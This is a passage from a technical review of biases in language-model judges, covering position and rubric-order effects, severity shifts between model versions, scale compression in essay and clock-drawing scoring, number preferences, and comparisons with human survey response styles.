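In the main experiment, two judges each compared 102 answers with exact copies, under both neutral and strict instructions. Neither judge picked a winner in any of the four conditions, though zero out of 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. The researchers later tested two more judges on the same material, and one picked a winner twice under the neutral instructions.

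A judge can pass this test by recognizing copies and still have an extreme position bias when the texts differ. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 ordinary duplicates. It also judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist items, with each pair shown in both orders, and chose the same position both times on 58 of them.

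A judge that always said "tie" would also pass. Under the strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B called a tie in 67 of the 204 comparisons where the benchmark named a better answer, up from one under the neutral instructions. Its agreement with the benchmark fell from 82% to 59%.

The duplicate test is easy to run and needs no human labels, so it is a good way to catch a faulty prompt or a judge that reports differences between identical answers. It can't replace a swap test on answers that differ.

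### Swapping the answers and counting ties

Suppose Judge A from the first table compares two chatbots, X and Y, on 100 questions. Of the 80 pairs it judges consistently, X wins 50 and Y wins 30. The other 20 go to whichever answer comes first. If X always comes first, X wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, and if X always comes second, it wins 50. The average is 60, which is X's 50 consistent wins plus half of the 20 flipped pairs. Counting each flipped pair as a tie, with half a point for each chatbot, gives the same result.

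Swapping therefore removes the net bias from a comparison over many questions, but it requires twice as many judgments. (Some ranking models instead estimate position bias as a separate term.) Swapping does not show which answer is better in a flipped pair, where the verdict changes with the order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that if one answer in each flipped pair is better, the accuracies of the two orders on these pairs add up to one, because exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Recording a flipped pair as a tie means only that the judge contradicted itself, which is weak evidence that the answers are equally good.

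Whether swapping the order of the answers improves agreement depends on whether a tie can be correct. In Soumik's sample from MT-Bench, people had called 24% of the pairs ties, and swapping raised agreement with them for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, swapping lowered agreement for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

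Part of the drop in accuracy on LLMBar comes from the scoring, which always counts a tie as wrong. When a judge's verdict changes after the answers are swapped, a single verdict is right half the time, averaged over the two orders. Calling these pairs ties should therefore lower accuracy by about half the flip rate, even if the judge's ability is unchanged.

The tie also discards the judge's reasons, which can be valuable. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and added one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The judge had to pick the sounder version. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately, but right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. These figures imply that it was right in exactly one order on 46% of the pairs and wrong in both on 11%. A developer who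 turned disagreements between the two orders into ties would get a winner on 54% of the pairs, and about 80% of those winners would be correct.

For the pairs that Opus 4.6 judged correctly in only one order, another model compared the reasons it gave for its correct verdict with a description of the planted flaw. The reasons identified the flaw in 92% of cases. Opus 4.6 had therefore usually found the flaw in one order, but it reached the opposite verdict when the order was reversed.

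The 92% overstates how easy it is to recover that information, because the checking model already knew what the flaw was. A developer without an answer key has two explanations that support opposite verdicts. Sending both to a person or a stronger judge would make more sense than recording a tie, although Ebadian and colleagues did not test this. Stronger models also produce fewer such cases. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs.

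Another remedy is to let the judge itself call two answers equal. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, adding this option to an overall comparison increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. Some judges chose "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Adding an answer option can therefore change a judge's other choices even if the judge rarely uses it.

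The option to answer "equal" worked better when judges compared the summaries on separate criteria and wrote an analysis first. Together, the option and the analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to judging the same criteria without either. But the judges then said "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%, so much of the improvement came from declining to choose. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show how often the summaries were equal.

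*LLMAdBench* (2026) shows that allowing ties doesn't solve the problem by itself. Its eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertising and could call a tie. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts failed to change correctly when the answers switched places, and the best judge failed on 24.4%.

### A rubric is a multiple-choice list

Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but it also keeps the judge from seeing how the answers differ. When Ebadian and colleagues had judges rate each proposal alone from 0 to 100, every judge's accuracy at telling the sound version from the flawed one fell, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

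Rubrics can also introduce order effects. A typical rubric lists five descriptions, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the judge picks the one that fits best. As with any multiple-choice question, the judge may favor an option because of its place in the list. The usual layout hides this preference because "Score 5" always comes last, so a judge that favors the last option looks lenient and one that favors the first looks severe.

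In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) separated each score from its position by reordering the list of scores. They used the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 (such as 2-3-4-5-1) and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so every score appears exactly twice in each position across the ten orderings. A judge with no position preference should then pick each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the texts are.

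The researchers tested six judges on chatbot answers, stories and summaries from four datasets. The judges' position preferences differed by model. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All the judges received the same prompt, so the difference in direction here comes from the models.

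For five of the six judges, position bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. Replacing a five-point rubric with a yes-or-no choice or a finer scale could therefore increase this bias.

Telling the judge to ignore the order left the preference almost unchanged, and describing the scores in running prose instead of a list made it about 21% stronger. Adding worked reference examples for both ends of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

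### Rotating the options

Suppose a judge gives the right score 80% of the time and otherwise picks whichever option comes last. With the scores in the usual order, from 1 to 5, a text that deserves a 3 gets an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. Rotation brings the average to 3.0, because each score comes last in two of the ten orderings and the last-option picks therefore average 3.

The correction isn't perfect for other texts. A text that deserves a 5 gets 5.0 with the usual order but 4.6 with rotation, because the stray picks now pull it toward the middle. A text that deserves a 1 gets 1.8 with the usual order and 1.4 with rotation. Rotation lowers every average by 0.4 without changing the ranking of the texts. A shift that is the same for all texts doesn't affect a judge's correlation with human ratings, so removing a position bias may not improve that correlation. It improves only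 if the bias also distorted the differences between texts, or if averaging several orderings reduces random error.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of collecting ten judgments on each text: using the ten balanced orderings, using ten random orderings, and repeating the usual order ten times. They had human ratings for the stories and the summaries, which gave 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Judgments from the balanced orderings correlated detectably better with the human ratings than those from the repeated order in eight of the 12 combinations, by up to 0.083, and detectably worse in none.

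The researchers conclude that rotation improves agreement mainly for strongly biased judges, though the pattern is loose. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest position preference but gained nothing on the stories, while Qwen3.5-27B had a weaker preference and gained 0.076.

Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. A developer also doesn't need all ten orderings, since three produced about 70% of the improvement and five about 85%. Using the usual order ten times produced only 8%, because the judge mostly repeated its answer at the lowest temperature setting.

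Order affected individual decisions more than the correlations suggest. For three of the datasets, Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts for each prompt, once with the balanced orderings and once with the repeated order. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts.

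Some of these changes may be ties that the balanced scores broke. A judge that gives the same score on every run produces whole-number averages, so ties for the highest score will be common among four candidates, while averages over ten different orderings rarely coincide. Whether or not there was a tie, a developer who trains a model on the judge's top choice would train it on different texts because of how the rubric was laid out.

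Rotating the scores does not vary the order of the criteria. When a judge scores several criteria at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, that order can also change the scores. Xu and colleagues detected this effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The same remedy applies, and random orders again did about as well as balanced ones.

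## How judges use rating scales

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings, but a judge can rank the texts in the same order as people do and still give scores very different from theirs.

### Identical rankings, different scores

Suppose human raters score ten essays from 1 to 5, with decimals possible because each score is an average over several criteria. Three judges score the same essays and rank them in the same order as the human raters. One judge is severe, one avoids the ends of the scale, and one uses only the range from 3 to 5. An essay passes if it scores at least 3.5.

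| Rater | Scores, weakest to strongest essay | Mean | Essays that pass | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.0 to 4.7, in steps of 0.3 | 3.35 | 5 | |
| Severe judge | 1.0 to 3.7, in steps of 0.3 | 2.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge that avoids the ends | 2.1 to 3.9, in steps of 0.2 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge that uses only 3 to 5 | 3.0 to 4.8, in steps of 0.2 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |

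A developer could use any of the three judges to find the best essay, but applying a pass mark would pass one essay or seven, depending on the judge.

The rankings stay perfect only if no two essays tie. If the judges had to round their scores to whole numbers, the two with a narrow range would each use only three different scores, and their rank correlation with the human averages would fall to 0.92. The severe judge's correlation would fall to 0.95.

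### Severity in an essay-scoring audit

Real judges differ in severity about as much as the invented ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Each judge scored the same 977 Portuguese essays three times, so differences between the judges' averages can't come from the essays. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies.

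Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays an average of 30 points above the human reference on the total scale from 0 to 1000, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The other ten judges scored them between 23 and 148 points below it. Yet all 12 judges' scores had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 149 points lower.

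The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters, so the zero point is uncertain. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the most lenient and most severe judges. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the judges score 1,400 English essays in four sets, each of which two trained people had rated. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven raters will usually span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

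Severity this large changes pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed under the human score but failed under the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate Nova Lite's average offset from the human scores, and removed it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. Removing an average offset can't correct disagreements about individual essays.

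### Severity depends on the task

A judge's severity on one set of essays poorly predicts its severity on another. Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe of the 11 judges on the Portuguese essays but ranked in the middle on the English ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, scored the English essays too low by an average of 19% of the score range. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the order of the judges mostly intact (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order much more (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also shifted some judges' scores by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

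The difference between judges can also be very small. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Which judge did the grading explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data. Each judge's average score differed from the panel's average by no more than 1.2% of full marks.

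Lin then removed parts of the rubric from 12 of the questions. Deleting the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer, where there was one, made no measurable difference. Deleting the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks relative to the full rubric. The intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from the answers rather than the judges, fell from 0.89 to 0.63.

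A judge has little to decide when there is an official answer to check against, but essays have none. Lin's judges hardly distinguished between the essays, whatever guidance they had, so the result doesn't show that a detailed rubric would fix essay scoring. The panel also contained only two models, and two models can agree by chance.

### Shifts between model versions

Upgrading a judge can change its severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, all five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift larger than chance would explain. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. They rose by 125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest shift was a 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

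A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would therefore record a drop of about three quarters of a standard deviation in its students' writing scores, even if the writing hadn't changed. Since all the models ran on one hosting platform, the shifts may come partly from the platform's software.

In four of the five comparisons, agreement with the human scores changed along with severity, as measured by weighted kappa, a statistic that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift, which would have made the shift hard to notice. Rescoring a fixed set of essays tests for a shift more directly and also measures its size. With 20 essays, this method detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100 essays.

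### Halo and other null findings

The audit's halo result reversed when Sunkavalli improved the comparison. The audit measured halo as the correlation that remained between separate criteria after a Rasch model had accounted for essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each criterion. It averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the trained human raters, which narrowly met the preregistered standard for excess halo. But the judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays and the human figure from two of the English sets.

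When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as human raters, their median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. On either set, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher value. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the initial result and treats the comparison with people as unresolved. Asking for each criterion in a separate call cut the judges' median halo on Portuguese essays from 0.31 to 0.16.

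Sunkavalli also tested whether removing each judge's severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only large reversals, so smaller ones could still be real.

The judges were less accurate than a second human rater on three of the four English sets, contrary to a further prediction that they would be as accurate. Repeating the judgments made the scores more stable, but the judges were still less accurate than the human rater.

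### Compressed scores in a clinical test

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied judges that avoid the ends of a scale. They used the Clock Drawing Test, a screen for cognitive impairment in which a person draws a clock showing 11:10. Raters score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 597 drawings from a US study of older people, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored them using a written rubric.

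GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best image model the researchers trained for the task. But of the 97 drawings labeled 0, it scored 57 as 1, and of the 100 labeled 5, it scored 60 as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a score of 5 to only three of the drawings labeled 5.

The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. The other removed the clinical terms, in case medical language made the models cautious.

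| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | Correct on drawings labeled 0 | Correct on drawings labeled 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical rubric and 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped mostly at the top of the scale, and removing the clinical terms made the scores worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the compression is intrinsic to the models. As evidence, they point out that GPT-5 could give a 5 and did so for 26 of the drawings labeled 4.

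An explanation other than avoiding the ends of the scale fits that figure better. A judge that only avoided the ends would still give more 5s to drawings labeled 5 than to drawings labeled 4, but GPT-5 gave 22 to drawings labeled 5 and 26 to drawings labeled 4. It may have used different criteria from the human raters to separate the two levels, which would explain why the scored examples helped there. Or the human labels may not separate the two levels reliably.

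### Regression to the mean

Unreliable labels can make an unbiased judge look as if it avoids the ends of the scale. Human labels contain random error, so some drawings labeled 5 deserved a 4, and some labeled 0 deserved a 1. A judge that scores every drawing correctly will therefore average less than 5 on the first group and more than 0 on the second. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever someone selects cases by an error-prone measurement and then measures them again.

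If quality and error both follow normal curves, an unbiased judge's average score for texts with the human label r is:

average judge score = μ + ρ(r − μ)

Here μ is the average quality of the texts and ρ is the reliability of the labels, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. With μ = 3 and ρ = 0.8, texts labeled 5 have an average quality of 4.6, and texts labeled 1 have an average quality of 1.4. A plot of the judge's scores against the labels would have a slope of 0.8, as if the judge had compressed the scale.

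A second, independent human score can distinguish compression by the judge from regression to the mean. The developer groups the texts by the first person's score, then compares the judge with the second person within each group. The second person's errors played no part in the grouping, so regression to the mean affects the judge and the second person equally. If the judge still scores the weak texts higher and the strong texts lower than the second person does, the judge is compressing the scale.

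Sunkavalli used this check on the English essays, which had two human scores each. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. They did not compress it on the third, and on the fourth the median judge stretched it. As a placebo, Sunkavalli put the first human rater in the judge's place and found the opposite of compression on the two sets where the judges had shown it. This was expected, because the essays were grouped by the first rater's scores, including that rater's errors. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each. On those, the judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 too low on the strongest fifth, but some of that must be regression to the mean.

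Zhang and colleagues had one label per drawing, so they could not apply the same check. Their sampling also made regression more likely. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 drawings in the test set had the label 0. When a label is that rare, even occasional labeling mistakes can account for a large share of the drawings that have it.

The trained image model is a partial control, since label errors should affect both models. GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the image model's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.096. GPT-5 erred toward the middle in 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for the image model. GPT-5 therefore probably compressed the scale somewhat, but less than its raw errors suggest.

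### The format of the scale

A judge's scores also depend on how the prompt presents the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took a rubric that listed scores from 1 to 5 and either put the scores in descending or random order or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. Across five judges and four benchmarks, these changes altered between 16% and 52% of the scores, mostly by one point. GPT-4o was among the steadier judges, with 16% to 28% of its scores changing.

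Changing the format of the rating scale affected judges' scores much more than it affected the correlation of those scores with human scores. On one benchmark, listing the scores in descending order changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores, but its rank correlation with the human scores only rose from 0.51 to 0.52. No format was best for every judge. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o and usually hurt Qwen3-8B.

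Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. A reference answer labeled as worth 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores and produced some of the highest correlations with human ratings. When the label was between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give scores close to it. The researchers had other models write a weaker answer for each lower score, so the judges may have adjusted their standards to the text of the reference answer rather than to the number.

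Renumbering the same five levels can also change how closely a model's ratings match human ones. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models rate the coherence of summaries on scales from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Qwen2.5-14B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.47 on the scale from 1 to 5 and 0.31 on the scale from 2 to 6. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was highest on the scale from 3 to 7.

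Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, subtracts a weighted share of a smaller related model's log-probability for each score from the judge's own, on the assumption that the two models favor the same numbers. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation from 0.39 to 0.44 on average over the four ranges, but made almost no difference on the usual 1-to-5 scale.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one side scores higher than the other. It was 0.853 for the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100. The 0 to 5 scale had the highest agreement overall, but its lead over 0 to 100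 was small, and on the MT-Bench questions the 0 to 10 scale had the highest agreement.

### Preferences for particular numbers

Some judges use only a small part of any scale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. The other eight judges varied their scores more.

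The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to contribute to the clustering of scores. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four small models before and after such training. When the trained versions rated translations from 0 to 9, their scores clustered around 8, even for language pairs with very different human scores. The raw versions spread their scores more widely, possibly because they followed the instructions poorly and answered almost at random. The trained versions still usually correlated better with the human scores. Changing the score range reduced the clustering more than adding randomness or recalibrating the outputs did, but the researchers found no rule for choosing the range.

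Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to measure number preferences directly and subtract them. They asked a model for a random integer within the score range, using ten differently worded prompts, and averaged the probability P(y) that it gave to each number y. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability, U. The correction for each number is:

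B(y) = log U − log P(y)

When the model judges a text, the method adds λB(y) to the model's raw log-scale value for each score, then converts the results into probabilities. The researchers chose the strength λ using texts with human scores. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

Suppose a judge picks 5 half the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, and picks each of the other numbers 12.5% of the time. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the weight of 5 by 0.4 and the weight of every other number by 1.6. If the judge was equally likely to give a text a 4 or a 5, the correction raises the probability of a 4 to 80% and lowers the text's average score from 4.5 to 4.2.

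The researchers tested five small open models. When the random-number prompt included the task instructions, their average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences, from 0.56 to 0.62 for their relatedness, and from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries. Most of the gain on similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average.

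The correction raised the average correlation for helpfulness ratings only from 0.13 to 0.14. Most of the models gave most texts a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the most common human score was 4. But the models seldom picked 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. A model can therefore prefer different numbers when it picks at random than when it judges a text, even when both prompts describe the same task.

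An older method, contextual calibration, measures the model's bias by replacing the text with a placeholder such as "N/A" and checking which scores the model favors. It did about as well overall, with higher average correlations on relatedness and helpfulness but lower ones on similarity and coherence.

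## Whether judges' biases resemble human response styles

A language model judge can favor "yes", the first answer or the number 4 without doing so for the reasons people do. Survey researchers designed their corrections for people, and those corrections rely on how people's biases behave. Five properties of human response styles matter here, and researchers can test a model for each:

- Independence from content: the tendency appears whatever the item says.
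- Stability: the same respondent shows it again on a later occasion.
- Generality: it carries over to other topics and answer formats.
- Direction: a change in the question moves the answers the same way it moves people's answers.
- Moderators: the tendency grows with the difficulty of the question and shrinks with ability and effort.

### The evidence in people

Krosnick's figures on people who agree with opposite statements show that their answers are partly independent of content. There is also good evidence that response styles are stable over time. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart, each covering a mixture of subjects and with no items in common. Acquiescence, disacquiescence, midpoint responding and extreme responding all had an important stable component, and demographics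 explained only a small part of it. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used random sets of items from a German panel study. A lasting trait accounted for 49% to 59% of the variance in people's response styles at any one time.

Because the items changed between occasions, these results also suggest that response styles hold across topics. Styles vary somewhat even within one sitting. In *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires* (2010), Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert compared nine models of how styles develop over a questionnaire. The best one combined a constant tendency with some carry-over from one part to the next. The evidence is mixed on whether styles depend on how people take the survey. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* (2010) reports that one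 researcher found equal acquiescence by mail, telephone and face to face, while two other teams found more by telephone than face to face.

The clearest human evidence on the direction of bias concerns the order of options. In the 1984 General Social Survey, a large US survey, interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared 905 people who saw the standard order with 446 who saw the reverse. Honesty, third on the standard card, was among the top three choices for 65.7% of people who saw that card and 48.4% of those who saw the reversed one. Good manners fell from 26.4% at the top of the list to 10.1% at the bottom. Krosnick and Alwin had predicted this primacy effect, a tendency to choose earlier options,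 for printed lists.

When interviewers read the options aloud, the effect usually favors the last option instead. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007), Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues analyzed 548 telephone experiments and found significant recency effects in 19.2% of them and significant primacy effects in 1.8%. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points by coming last.

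Both studies also give evidence about what makes order effects stronger or weaker. In Krosnick and Alwin's study, order significantly affected all six qualities at the two ends of the list among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, but only one of the six among people with more education and larger vocabularies. In the telephone experiments, recency was stronger for questions that were hard to understand and for those that came after many others. *Can you tell people’s cognitive ability level from their response patterns* cites studies that link lower cognitive ability to more acquiescence and more extreme responding. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, cite evidence that people also acquiesce more when their mental workload is higher.

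*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, that people automatically accept a statement while they take in its meaning and reconsider it only afterwards. Reconsidering takes effort, and a person who skips it agrees with the statement.

### Survey questions for nine models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, made the first broad comparison of models with these human patterns. They changed questions from a US opinion panel in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding a "don't know" or middle category. As a control, they added typos and scrambled letters, which don't usually change people's answers. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times.

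A model that resembled people would shift its answers in the same direction as people after the five rewordings and not change them after the spelling changes. None of the nine models did both, and all of them changed their answers significantly after some of the spelling changes. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but spelling changes affected its answers on three of the five sets of questions.

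People with firm opinions are less affected by question wording. If the same were true of models, a model whose 50 answers were spread over many options should have shifted more than one that always gave the same answer. Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the spread of a model's answers and the size of its shift. Huang later found larger biases on moral dilemmas where a model was undecided, so this result may depend on the models or the questions.

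The acquiescence results are the weakest part of the study. For the acquiescent version, the researchers turned two-way choices into questions such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" Braun objects that the answer to a negative question is ambiguous. Braun's own counts support the objection, since all five models in Braun's study answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?" in English, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A change in the answers could therefore come from the negative wording alone.

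### Trait and bias in 56 models

Reverse items avoid this problem, because they don't require a neutral version of the question. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Their measure of agreement is twice the bias b in the equation for forward and reverse items. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, so b was 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and 1.5 for the other two, so b was 0.75. The average among about a million people was close to zero, but GPT-4's value was within the human range, higher than 89% of people's.

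All three models leaned towards agreement, as acquiescent people do. But when Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had also completed, some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

They also worked out how much of the difference between respondents comes from bias. For each respondent, the average answer is F = θ + b on forward items and R = 2m − θ + b on reverse items, where θ is now the respondent's own trait, such as extraversion. The constant 2m doesn't vary, and random errors on different items are unrelated, so neither affects the covariance of F and R across respondents:

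Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b)

= −Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + Var(b)

= Var(b) − Var(θ)

The two middle terms cancel. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the covariance is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward averages also have high reverse averages, so the covariance is positive.

When θ and b are also uncorrelated, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), apart from a random error that is small with this many items. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

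Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ)/2

In people, ρ ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. In models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. Bias therefore accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

These shares describe differences between respondents, so they don't mean that 81% to 90% of a model's score is bias. They could be high simply because all the models have nearly the same personality. But the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale, where answers unrelated to content would put them. Five of the 56 models gave every item the same number, which puts their estimates of θ exactly at the midpoint. Without those five, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

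Bias can also make a model look reliable. Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 questionnaires and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. On measures where almost all items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation was about zero. Across the 29 measures, the share of reverse items correlated with apparent consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

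Each model's biases were stable, but they were more alike between two questionnaires than between a questionnaire and a behavioral task. Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 for the five traits, and never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

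### Models answering as Lithuanian employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding in language models and in 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave profiles of real employees, with details such as age and role, to 37 models, which then completed the same workplace questionnaires as those employees.

The models acquiesced slightly more than the employees, by 0.24 of the standard deviation between people. Individual models varied widely, from 0.54 below the human level for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and 29 models were above it. The models differed more from people in how they used the scale. Their rate of extreme answers was 0.22 lower and their rate of midpoint answers was 0.17 higher. Their answers also varied less within a single questionnaire, with a standard deviation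 of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for people. Neither an instruction to avoid these biases nor examples of real people's answers eliminated these differences.

Some of this compression may come from missing information. A model given only a few facts about an employee can reasonably answer as a typical employee would, and typical answers are less extreme than those of most individuals. This makes the result weaker evidence of a midpoint style.

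The audit also seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues, because forward and reverse items correlated negatively in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked. The covariance equation can explain the difference. Meyer and colleagues compared different models, each with its own bias. The audit compared many simulated employees played by the same model, so θ varied with the profile while the bias b probably stayed much the same. A constant bias has no variance, so the correlation is negative however large the bias is.

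The same applies to a judge that grades many texts. Its forward and reverse scores will have a strong negative correlation across texts even if it adds a full point to every answer, so a developer has to look at the average scores to find the bias.

### Possible causes

A language model picks its answer by giving a probability to each possible token (a word or piece of a word). Some tokens may start with a high probability whatever the question is. Hasan and colleagues interpret their 29 models' leanings towards "yes" or "no" this way, and note that calibration can often remove such preferences. This explanation fits biases that run in both directions, since the tokens that start with a high probability can differ between models. It also fits the five models that repeated one number throughout.

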